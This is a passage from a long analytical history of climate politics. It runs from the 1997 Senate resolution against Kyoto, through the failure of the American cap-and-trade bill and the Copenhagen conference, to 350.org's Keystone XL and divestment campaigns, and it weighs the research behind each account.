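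The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised against signing any agreement that would limit rich countries' emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a vote of 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997, with five senators absent. The resolution was not binding. But the Berlin Mandate was based on exempting developing countries, so every senator present had advised against the only kind of treaty under negotiation, four months before the Kyoto conference opened.

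The senators who voted unanimously for the resolution disagreed about whether climate change was a problem. Hagel did not accept that it was. He told colleagues that scientists had not "even come close" to concluding that there was a problem, and cited three sceptical scientists who had testified to Congress (Congressional Record, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997). In a statement printed in the Congressional Record, Byrd worried that the treaty would hurt American industry while failing to deal with "a looming threat to the global environment". Senators who wanted strong climate policy, including John Kerry and Barbara Boxer, also voted for the resolution. The resolution itself affirmed a need for global action, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the treaty, complained in *Seizing the High Ground* that its own side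 was conceding the main point.

The attack on the IPCC also lasted longer in Washington than among diplomats. Hagel put a newspaper article by the physicist Fred Singer into the record. Singer argued that only a handful of people had written the summary credited to 2,500 scientists, and quoted an IPCC author who found it "peculiar" that policymakers had the final say. Approving the text line by line had made governments more committed to the findings, but Singer saw it as evidence of political interference.

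It is hard to say how much of this the coalition caused. Its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million, a small sum for national politics, though an allied group spent $13 million on advertisements against the treaty in the autumn of 1997. Brulle says its lobbying contributed to the Senate vote, and in Grist's *how the global climate coalition derailed climate action* he calls its campaign an enormous success. But the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and the largest farmers' organisation also opposed a treaty that exempted developing countries. With labour, farmers and manufacturers all opposed, the treaty would have struggled to win 67 votes even without the coalition. Several of the claims about the coalition's influence come from its own executives and its public relations firm, who had reason to exaggerate. Brulle also notes that he studied only one of several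 industry coalitions and did not examine its links with think tanks.

### The American exit and the treaty's survival

The United States signed the protocol in November 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. His negotiators had hoped to bring developing countries in through emissions trading, which might have met the Senate's condition, but they failed. When the coalition tried to raise money for another publicity campaign, its members would not pay, because they thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate had already made ratification impossible.

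President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001. Talking points for a meeting that June between administration officials and the coalition included the statement that he had done so partly on the basis of the coalition's input. This is the best single piece of evidence for the coalition's influence, though officials preparing to meet a friendly lobby are likely to exaggerate its influence. The coalition announced its closure in January 2002.

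After Bush's decision, other governments finished the treaty's rules, but without the United States they could not reach the 55% threshold unless Russia ratified. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russian entry to the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005 (LegaCarta, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*), more than seven years after governments adopted it and without the United States, the largest emitter among the industrialised countries.

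### Whether Kyoto cut emissions

Docena cites estimates that global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 1% a year in the 1990s and about 3% a year in the following decade. Most of the acceleration came from countries without emissions limits under the treaty, above all China, so the global totals are a poor measure of how the treaty affected countries with limits.

Comparing countries with and without binding limits is also misleading. Governments that expected their emissions to fall had less to lose by ratifying, and those emissions might have fallen anyway. Researchers have tried to correct for this in two ways.

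Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto limits. Governments that join one international agreement tend to join others, and belonging to a war crimes court should not affect how much coal a country burns. If countries whose commitment the method predicts also cut their emissions more, the treaty is a plausible cause. They also measured emissions in two ways. Domestic emissions are those released within a country's borders, and its carbon footprint covers what its residents consume:

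footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

Binding limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7%. They had no measurable effect on carbon footprints, because imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of domestic ones. On this estimate, the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) later found that limits increased the carbon in imports from countries without limits by about 8%, a shift economists call leakage. Hagel had warned the Senate about leakage in 1997, citing a draft Department of Energy report that predicted limits on six heavy industries would mainly move production and emissions to countries outside the treaty.

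*The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (Maamoun, 2019) estimates that the participating countries emitted about 7% less than they would have without the treaty. It uses a synthetic control method, which compares each country's emissions with those of a weighted combination of countries without limits. The weights make the two follow the same path before the treaty, and the gap between them afterwards is the estimated effect.

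The two studies therefore find almost the same cut in domestic emissions. Maamoun's is more favourable to Kyoto mainly because it counts only emissions released within each country, while Aichele and Felbermayr also count emissions from making traded goods. A 7% domestic cut is an achievement for a treaty with weak penalties, but it does much less for the climate if production has moved abroad.

The finding that leakage cancelled the whole cut is less certain. Members of the International Criminal Court differ from non-members in other ways. Many, for example, belong to the European Union, which had its own climate and trade policies. China also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports then grew rapidly. That growth affected countries with and without emissions limits, so it does not by itself account for the result, but it may have affected the two groups unequally. The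 data also stop in 2007, a year before the limits applied. The evidence suggests that Kyoto modestly reduced emissions in the countries it covered, and that shifting production abroad undid some, perhaps all, of that reduction.

### How climate became a party issue in the United States

In 1997 climate change divided the American parties less than it does now. The Senate vote was unanimous, and in Gallup polls of the late 1990s about half of each party's supporters said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so (Dunlap and McCright, *A Widening Gap*, 2008). The Senate had divided too by October 2003, when it voted 55 to 43 against a bill by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman to limit emissions. Only a few Republicans supported the bill.

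McCright and Dunlap attribute much of this to conservative think tanks. Their paper *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) traces the work of 14 of them between 1990 and 1997, including their reports, their press conferences and the sceptical scientists they promoted. They see the Republican victory in the 1994 congressional elections as the turning point. It gave Republicans control of the committees, whose chairmen choose witnesses, and a small group of sceptics then testified about as often as leading mainstream climate scientists. A senator listening to the hearings could reasonably have thought climate scientists were evenly split. The witnesses Hagel cited in 1997 came from such hearings.

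In a wider review, Brulle (2020) similarly argues that organised opposition changed both how Americans saw climate change and what politicians did about it. J. Timmons Roberts, a sociologist at Brown University, blames the libertarian movement in particular. In the Institute at Brown for Environment & Society's *Understanding Delay on Climate Change* (2020), he describes planning documents in which the movement's leaders set out a long-term programme of lobbying, campaign contributions, public relations, and funding for universities and think tanks.

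The opposition worked hard, but it is unclear whether it changed voters' minds directly, since few voters read think-tank reports or watch committee hearings. To test this, Merkley and Stecula analysed years of American climate coverage in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018) and found that politicians appeared in it far more often than organised sceptics did. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared the timing of messages in the news with opinion polls. Messages from Democratic politicians were common, and scepticism among Republican voters tended to rise after them. Merkley and Stecula concluded that Republican voters were reacting against prominent Democrats more than they were following sceptics or even their own leaders.

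Al Gore fits this explanation well. As vice-president he was the country's best-known advocate of climate action, and he flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks. In 2000 he ran for president against Bush. Republicans could tell which side Gore was on without knowing any climate science.

Timing alone cannot prove the point, because some other event might have prompted both the Democrats' speeches and the Republicans' doubts. The think tanks may also have had more influence than the study shows, since they aimed much of their work at politicians, and a Republican senator who repeats a think tank's argument appears in the news as a politician. Organised opposition probably gave Republican leaders reasons to reject climate policy, and voters probably adopted that position mainly out of party loyalty. Advocates cannot easily avoid this problem, because they need prominent politicians' support to pass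 a law, and when two parties are hostile to each other, a prominent supporter in one can put off voters in the other.

### Publicising the consensus

Advocates answered the doubt by telling people how strongly scientists agreed. Their opponents also thought this agreement mattered. In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz warned his party that voters would change their views on global warming if they believed the science was settled, and advised Republicans to keep stressing uncertainty.

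The historian Naomi Oreskes provided the first widely quoted measurement of scientific agreement in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 and listed under the words "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that people were changing the climate, and none disagreed. The remaining quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

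*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) repeated the exercise with 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of those that did, 97.1% agreed that people were causing it, which is the source of the familiar 97% figure. Critics objected that this figure left out the papers that took no position, and that the study relied on volunteers from a website that campaigns against climate scepticism. The first objection is weak, since few researchers use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. Cook's team also asked researchers to rate their own papers, and 97.2% of the papers rated as taking a position agreed that people were causing warming.

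*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden et al., 2015) proposed that people who learn that scientists agree become more certain that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. They would then worry more, and so support action. An experiment with about 1,100 Americans appeared to support this.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought the approach misunderstood why people disagree. He argued that when a question has come to stand for group loyalty, people judge experts by whether they agree with the group. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), he and two colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied only the conclusion he reached. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his view of climate risk matched their cultural values. Kahan also noted that campaigners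 had been publicising the consensus for years while the parties moved further apart. In a 2017 reanalysis of the 2015 experiment, he argued that the message had changed people's estimates of scientific agreement but little else.

The largest test since then partly supports each side. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, some also read that most scientists consider it a crisis, and a control group read neither statement. The researchers report effects as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

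| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, and possibly zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

If one person were picked at random from those who read the message and one from those who did not, the reader would give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63% of the time. The reader would hold the stronger belief in climate change only about 52% or 53% of the time, where 50% means no effect. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no difference.

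The message worked better on people on the right and on people who distrusted climate scientists, because they had underestimated the agreement by more. Kahan's theory might lead one to expect people on the right to reject it. But the experiment supports his practical complaint, because the message corrected a factual mistake and did little to create political support, even though participants answered straight after reading it, with no politician or advertisement arguing the other side. The samples were not representative of their countries.

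Grundmann and Stehr (2012), whose book Allan summarises in *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem*, take a harsher view. They think the belief that scientific consensus could settle climate policy has "failed spectacularly", because consensus leaves open which energy technologies to develop, what policies the public will support, and how to reconcile the interests of rich and poor countries. The Senate debate of 1997 supports them on the last two points. Byrd already believed the threat was real but objected to who would pay, so a more convincing account of the science would not have changed his vote.

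## The insider strategy succeeds in Britain and fails in Washington and Copenhagen, 2005 to 2010

The Kyoto limits ran only to 2012 and did not cover the United States. From 2005 campaigners therefore sought national climate laws, above all an American one, and a treaty to succeed Kyoto. Governments later agreed to conclude that treaty in Copenhagen in December 2009. Britain passed a climate law in 2008 almost without opposition. An American bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, and the Copenhagen conference produced no treaty. All three efforts relied mainly on experts, lobbyists and bargaining, though the British one had far more organised public support.

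### A British law with voters behind it

Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with a single demand, a law requiring the British government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% a year. The group had already drafted a bill, which MPs from several parties presented to Parliament. Supporters then asked their MPs to sign a motion backing it. By Friends of the Earth's count, nearly 200,000 people took part, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed.

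The motion had no legal force, and the Labour government did not want a binding law at first. Competition between the parties helped change its mind. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to modernise his party's image and called for a climate bill in September 2006. In October the Stern Review, a study for the Treasury, concluded that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. The government announced its own bill in November. Bryony Worthington, who had worked on the Friends of the Earth campaign, joined the civil servants drafting it.

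The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, after the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3. It required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament changed the target to net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country emits. The act also requires ministers to set five-year limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance. The first budget, for 2008 to 2012, allowed the equivalent of 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 604 million a year. The third, for 2018 to 2022, allowed about 509 million a year.

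An independent body of experts, the Committee on Climate Change, recommends the size of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject its advice but must explain why. Unlike the IPCC, which avoids recommending policies, the committee has to recommend a specific figure. The Act sets no fine for missing a budget, but campaigners can sue. In 2022 Friends of the Earth and two other groups won a High Court ruling that the government had not adequately explained how its plans would meet the budgets.

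Friends of the Earth got a higher 2050 target than the 60% in the government's draft, because the new committee advised 80% while the bill was still in Parliament. It did not get yearly targets, which Britain could have missed because of a single cold winter.

The campaign was well designed, since MPs could easily understand the demand and hear about it from constituents. But it also had advantages that American campaigners lacked. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills, and coal mining, once a huge industry, employed only a few thousand people by then. The Act also set no carbon price and left later ministers to decide who would pay for the cuts, the question that had united the US Senate against Kyoto.

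### The bargain behind the American bill

The main American effort came from the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, which went public in January 2007. It brought together more than two dozen company heads and the leaders of large environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. *Naming the Problem*, by the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), describes USCAP's work in detail, based on interviews, press reports and a book by the journalist Eric Pooley.

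The partnership wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which companies would trade emission permits under a falling national limit, much as countries could under Kyoto. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, with support from both parties, and it had worked at a lower cost than expected. The environmental groups hoped to repeat that success. They assumed that Republicans listened to business, so a plan that large companies had helped write would attract Republican votes.

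Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to long negotiations over how fast emissions should fall and which industries would get free permits. The partnership published its plan on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president.

Skocpol thinks the bargaining was lopsided. A company could help write the plan while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups couldn't do the same, because they needed a law and the talks would have collapsed if they had attacked their own compromise. So they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets, which let a company pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making its own.

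The resulting bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, passed the House in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. If those eight had voted the other way, the bill would have failed by 211 votes to 220.

In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by filibuster, which takes 60 votes to overcome. Democrats held about 60 seats for part of this period, but those from coal and oil states would not support the bill, so it needed Republican votes. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, had already backed away. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who was negotiating a compromise, withdrew in the spring of 2010, citing a dispute over immigration. An explosion on a BP oil rig that April made it harder to win over oil-state senators with concessions on drilling. In July, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, dropped the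 bill without a vote.

### What happened at Copenhagen

USCAP had hoped Obama would sign a law in time for the Copenhagen conference. Instead, his negotiators arrived in December 2009 with an offer that depended on Congress passing one. They proposed to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, the figure in the House bill. Other governments remembered that Clinton had signed the Kyoto Protocol and never sent it to the Senate.

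Campaigners and many governments wanted a binding treaty with emission limits for rich countries, including the United States, some commitment from large developing countries such as China, and money to help poor ones. More than 100 national leaders attended the Copenhagen conference. On the last day, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text among themselves, the Copenhagen Accord. It recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C and let each country choose its own emissions pledge. Rich countries promised $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Several governments, including those of Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the text or to the way a few countries had written it, so the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

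The largest march outside the talks took place on 12 December. Danish police detained more than 900 people that day, most of whom had done nothing violent, and a court later ruled the mass detentions unlawful. As the leaders arrived, the UN cut the number of campaigners allowed into the building from thousands to a few hundred at most, so most of the insiders lost access just as the final bargaining began. The crowds got plenty of coverage, but there is little sign that they changed the text. A march in Denmark could put little pressure on the senators in Washington who constrained the American position, or on the Chinese government, which did not answer to voters.

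### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol argues in a 2013 report that the American campaign failed because its leaders misjudged politics and lacked organised public support. She compares it with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010 under the same president and Congress and in the same recession.

Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they had an outside partner in Health Care for America Now, a coalition of trade unions, consumer groups and community organisations. It spent a modest $47 million over about two years connecting existing groups across the country. Members of its steering committee agreed on detailed principles and had to commit staff and money. The coalition accepted the main Democratic plan but pushed for a government-run insurance option, which gave left-wing activists a reason to take part. In January 2010 the Democrats lost their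 sixtieth Senate vote when a Republican, Scott Brown, won a seat in Massachusetts. The coalition gave up the insurance option and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest.

Climate campaigners had more money. Foundations committed $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new funder of climate work in several countries. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of $80 million to $100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works, which began only after the House vote, spent about $50 million on advertising. The advertisements promised "green jobs" and energy independence in general terms, while opponents told families they would pay up to $3,100 a year more for fuel and electricity. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

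After Scott Brown's victory, nobody pushed for the climate bill the way the health coalition pushed for health reform. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth US and other groups thought the bill gave too much to polluters, and their opposition hardened when Senate negotiators offered to remove the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases.

The other half of her argument concerns the Republican Party. She tracks the scores, from 0 to 100, that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters moved much less at first, and their concern about global warming even rose in 2006 and early 2007, when Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a new IPCC assessment were in the news. The share of all Americans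 who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about it rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007.

It then fell, and Skocpol attributes much of the fall among Republicans to conservative media, above all Fox News, which broadcast 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. In February 2007 the channel carried one straightforward report on the IPCC's findings, then began presenting them as politically motivated that same evening. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that appeared in early 2009, also threatened politicians' careers. It formed about 900 local groups, whose members confronted Democrats at public meetings that summer. Along with wealthy donors, it also backed challengers to Republicans who compromised, and USCAP's company heads had little to offer senators who feared losing their party's nomination.

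Skocpol's evidence about politicians is better than her evidence about voters. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in May 2010 and Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina lost his in June, both before Reid gave up on the bill. McCain was also fighting a challenger from the right. Mike Castle of Delaware, whom she also cites, lost only in September, too late to have scared anyone away from the bill. As for voters, Fox changed its coverage in the same month that Gore won an Academy Award. Republican voters may have been following Fox or, as Merkley and Stecula's later work on party cues would suggest, reacting against Gore, and annual polls cannot separate the two effects.

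### The recession, the president and the filibuster

Several people who had worked on the bill or written about it disputed Skocpol's conclusions. One objection was that the recession had made any such law impossible. The economist Matthew Kahn, in *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (Legal Planet, 2013), cites his research with Matthew Kotchen, which found that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose. Skocpol's answer is that health reform passed in the same recession. That shows a large reform was possible, but the climate bill was more vulnerable to the recession. Michael Grunwald pointed out in *Time* that health insurance at least related to people's economic worries, while a carbon cap would have raised their energy bills.

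The blogger Joe Romm, writing in Grist, blamed Obama for putting health reform first and never giving a major speech on climate. Skocpol replied that Obama had helped round up votes for the House bill, and that no speech would have won over Republican senators who faced punishment in their home states. David Roberts, who disagreed with her on much else, agreed in Grist that Obama "could not have changed the outcome".

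Romm's better argument is that Democrats could have tried to avoid the filibuster by using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, as they did to finish health reform. Citing Pooley's book, he says Reid raised the idea in March 2009 with Jim Rogers, head of the power company Duke Energy, and Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund, and they talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote rule as his guarantee that the bill would suit his company. If this account is right, USCAP's leaders helped to rule out the easiest way to pass a law in order to keep a business partner.

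In her rejoinder in Grist, Skocpol says this route was never open, because more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule it out for climate legislation. She also sees no evidence for Romm's claim that 51 senators supported the bill. The House vote suggests that the Senate vote would have been very close. About 17% of House Democrats voted no. If the same share of the 60 Senate Democrats had done so, the bill would have had 50 votes, with the vice-president to break the tie. But coal and farming states have more weight in the Senate than in the House.

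A later law gives Romm's argument some support. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, through reconciliation and without any Republican votes. But it consisted mostly of subsidies and put no general price on carbon, and Washington Monthly describes business opposition to it as muted. Needing only a simple majority under reconciliation helped the bill pass, but so did containing less to alarm people.

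### Whether a movement would have saved the bill

Skocpol's comparison with health reform is the weakest part of her case. Grunwald complained that her report contains no evidence that the health coalition changed a single vote. He argued that health reform passed through the same kind of dealing she criticises, including secret agreements with drug companies and favours for wavering senators. Skocpol concedes that the Washington insiders she interviewed dismissed the coalition's work, though she suspects House members noticed it more.

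Roberts raised a different problem in a second Grist article. The health coalition only had to keep Democrats together on something their party had wanted for decades, and it won over no Republicans. A climate movement would have had to convert coal-state Democrats or make Republicans defy their own voters, which is much harder. So even if the coalition did save health reform, a similar one might not have been enough to pass a climate bill.

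Pooley, who by then worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, defended USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that campaigners had always meant to combine inside bargaining with outside pressure, but had handled the outside pressure badly in the short time they had. He credited USCAP with ending corporate America's effective veto and getting the bill through the House. He was defending his employer, but the House result gives his claim some support. He also admitted that environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them. This supports Skocpol's argument more than his, since the concessions that had kept companies in the partnership were among the things those groups disliked.

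Both sides may be reading too much into one defeat. Roberts thought that with a different Senate rule or a later recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would have praised USCAP's cleverness. Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?* cites research on lobbying which finds that defenders of the status quo nearly always win in Congress because a bill can be stopped at so many stages. On that view, a narrow failure need not mean anyone made a mistake. Skocpol worries that calling the defeat a near miss would lead campaigners to make small corrections and try the same thing again.

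I think the change in the Republican Party was the most important reason climate legislation failed in Washington, and almost every participant in the debate accepted it as a main cause. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) notes that few political analysts foresaw the Tea Party either.

 The misjudgement was common, then, but it still left USCAP relying on Republican votes that were no longer available.

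### A dividend for every citizen

Skocpol's remedy is a broad movement on the centre left, built around cap and dividend. The government would sell all the permits and return most of the money to citizens in equal payments. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, had proposed a version in December 2009. Their bill was 39 pages long, compared with more than a thousand for cap and trade, and would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year.

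Skocpol expects people who receive the payments to defend the policy. Social Security, the American state pension, gave older people a benefit to protect, and they have voted and lobbied for it ever since. A yearly cheque might build similar support for a carbon limit. It would also counter the charge that climate policy makes ordinary families poorer, since people on low incomes spend less on energy than the rich and would usually get back more than they paid. In her rejoinder, Skocpol suggested returning 75 to 80% of the revenue. She does not claim that the Cantwell-Collins bill could have passed in 2010, because it had no organised support.

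Mike Tidwell, who ran a regional climate group, backed her from experience. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight* (2013), he said conservative farmers in Nebraska understood cap and dividend but not cap and trade. Roberts was doubtful. The little polling there was suggested that people did not trust the government to send the cheques and would rather it spent the money on clean energy. Romm thought business would have opposed the plan and that it would not have won even a majority of Democrats.

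Canada has since tried something similar. From 2019 its federal government charged for carbon in fuel and returned most of the money to households. The Conservative opposition campaigned against the charge as a tax, and a Liberal government scrapped the consumer part of it in 2025. The payments alone did not build enough support to protect the policy, but this does not refute Skocpol's whole proposal, because Canada lacked the kind of mass movement she wanted.

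### What campaigners concluded

The groups drew different lessons, and Skocpol noticed that most decided to do more of what they already preferred. The Environmental Defense Fund still wanted bipartisan agreements, though Pooley accepted that it needed louder local support. The Sierra Club, under a new director, took a harder line against coal and oil companies. Advocates of clean technology asked for public investment instead of a carbon price. Roberts wanted campaigners to stop pursuing a national law for now and defend the renewable energy standards that 29 states already had, because each local programme gave more people a stake in the next one.

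According to Slow Boring, climate funders largely accepted Skocpol's diagnosis that the campaign had been too elite. Unlike the lobbying research, her report included advice they could act on.

The writer Bill McKibben, a founder of the campaign group 350.org, thought the insider strategy had been worth trying. But he wrote in Grist that the green lobbyists had no movement behind them, and that senators could see they "lacked the ability to inflict pain or offer reward". He had spent two decades writing books in the belief that leaders would act once the scientific argument was settled. He later told Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act* that campaigners had won that argument and were still losing, because the fight was about "money and power". He and 350.org set out to build the movement the lobbyists had lacked.

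## 350.org, pipelines and divestment, 2007 to 2015

McKibben had started organising before the Senate bill failed. In April 2007 he and a few students and recent graduates of Middlebury College in Vermont coordinated about 1,400 local events across the United States to ask Congress for an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The next year the same group founded 350.org to try coordinating local events worldwide. 350.org later shifted its target from governments in general to one pipeline, and then to the whole fossil-fuel industry.

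### A scientific threshold becomes a name

The 350 in 350.org came from *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), a paper by James Hansen and nine colleagues. Carbon dioxide then made up about 385 of every million molecules of air, up from about 280 before industrialisation. Hansen's team studied ancient climates and counted slow changes, such as the melting of ice sheets, that most estimates left out. They concluded that 385 was already too high to preserve the climate people had adapted to. They suggested 350 as an "initial objective", to be adjusted as evidence accumulated, and thought the final target probably needed to be lower.

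350.org took its name and its demand from this provisional figure. The number could be understood in any language, and anyone who knew the current carbon dioxide level could see that it had to fall. Like Toronto's 20% target, the number was useful mainly because people could remember it. But the threshold was a proposal by one research team, Hansen's, and the IPCC had not endorsed it. Even that team expected a return to 350 to take decades once most coal burning had ended.

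350.org held its first global day of action on 24 October 2009, six weeks before the Copenhagen conference. It asked volunteers to organize any event they liked, display the number 350 and send in a photograph. *Get Ready to Join 350* (Rowell, 2009) describes a web-based network that claimed nearly 200,000 activists. 350.org also belonged to the Climate Action Network, the insiders' lobbying alliance, whose *350 Global Day of Climate Action on October 24th* (2009) credits many partners.

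People in 181 countries held more than 5,200 events, according to Democracy Now!'s *International Day of Climate Action Marked in 181 Nations* (2009). On the shores of the Dead Sea, Israelis formed a giant 3, Palestinians a 5 and Jordanians a 0. Organisers showed the photographs on screens in Times Square, as GOOD's *The global climate movement comes of age* (2009) reports. A gathering of twenty people would not normally make the news, but these events did because thousands of them took place on the same day and used the same number.

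350.org called it the most widespread day of political action in history, referring to the number of places involved. There was no reliable count of people. The protesters demanded a strong treaty from every government at once, so no single leader would face consequences for ignoring the demand, and the Copenhagen summit produced no treaty.

### Keystone XL

The Keystone XL pipeline gave campaigners a single decision-maker to pressure. The Canadian company TransCanada proposed it in 2008 to carry crude oil from Alberta towards refineries on the Texas coast. Because the pipeline crossed the border, it needed a presidential permit, which President Obama could refuse without a Senate vote. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric*, an academic analysis, describes this approach as putting pressure on local decisions to produce wider effects.

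Indigenous communities and Nebraska ranchers were already fighting the Keystone XL pipeline when McKibben and others called for sit-ins outside the White House. Over two weeks in August and September 2011, police arrested 1,253 people there. Organisers asked participants to dress smartly and wear their old Obama campaign badges to remind the president that he would need their help in 2012. In November about 10,000 people surrounded the White House. Four days later the State Department put off its decision until after the election to study another route through Nebraska.

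The protests probably contributed to the delay, but Nebraska's Republican governor had also objected to the route. About two-thirds of Americans favoured building the pipeline in a Pew poll of March 2013. Obama was responding to a minority that cared a great deal and belonged to his own coalition.

The delay mattered because the pipeline's prospects then changed with each president.

| Date | Decision |
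|---|---|
| January 2012 | Obama rejects the first application, after Congress sets a deadline |
| February 2015 | Obama vetoes a bill approving the pipeline |
| November 2015 | Obama rejects the second application |
| March 2017 | Trump grants a permit |
| January 2021 | Biden revokes it on his first day in office |
| April 2026 | Trump permits a different line that would reuse some Keystone XL pipe |

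After Trump granted the pipeline a permit, opponents sued, and in 2018 a federal judge stopped construction because the environmental review was inadequate. The company, by then called TC Energy, had not finished the pipeline when Biden took office, and it abandoned the project in June 2021.

The effect on the climate is harder to judge. In 2014 the State Department concluded that the oil would probably reach the market by other routes, mainly rail, so refusing one pipeline would have little effect on Alberta's production. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute objected that extra oil lowers the world price, so people burn more. They estimated that the pipeline could add up to 110 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, four times the department's highest figure. Their estimate assumes that the oil would otherwise have stayed in the ground, and much of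 it did not. Canada now sends the United States 4.4 million barrels a day, according to Reuters' *Trump signs order authorizing oil pipeline project partially reviving Keystone XL* (2026), roughly twice as much as in 2010. The campaign stopped a pipeline and may have slowed the growth of the oil sands, but they kept growing.

The new line, proposed by South Bow and Bridger Pipeline, would end in Wyoming and carry up to 550,000 barrels a day, about two-thirds of Keystone XL's planned volume (KIOS, *Trump gives the go-ahead for a major new Canada-U.S. oil pipeline*, 2026). Bridger hopes to finish it by late 2028 or early 2029, around the time Trump leaves office. Fifteen years after the sit-ins, political risk still concerns the pipeline's investors. South Bow has customers committed to 465,000 barrels a day for 20 years but will not make its final investment decision until 2027 (The Canadian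 Press, *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama*, 2026). Its chief executive, Bevin Wirzba, said in May that the company needed assurance that a later president would not cancel the permit (Western Standard, *South Bow wary of reviving Keystone XL without stronger US permit guarantees*).

### The case for divestment

In July 2012 McKibben published an essay in *Rolling Stone* that cast the whole fossil fuel industry as the opponent. He wrote that people could release about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and keep a four-in-five chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Burning the reserves that companies and oil states already held would release about 2,795 billion tonnes. To keep that chance, about four-fifths of those reserves had to stay in the ground, although investors had priced the companies' shares on the expectation that they would be sold.

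350.org and student groups then pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Gunningham (2018), in *Mobilising civil society*, summarises the moral argument that if it is wrong to wreck the climate, it is wrong to profit from wrecking it. He writes that the campaign ostensibly targeted investors but was really aimed at the industry. Students could do little about ExxonMobil directly, but they could occupy the office of a university president, who had to respond to them.

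According to David Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, 749 institutions with about $5.5 trillion in investments had joined the divestment campaign by September 2017. Fossil-fuel shares made up only a small part of that total, and some institutions had promised to sell only their coal holdings.

### What divestment did to fossil-fuel companies

The researchers Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman concede in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* that the campaign had little effect on the share prices of major companies. Oil shares fell after 2014, but so did the price of oil. The shares recovered strongly in 2021 and 2022, when the oil price rose again, even though many more institutions had divested by then.

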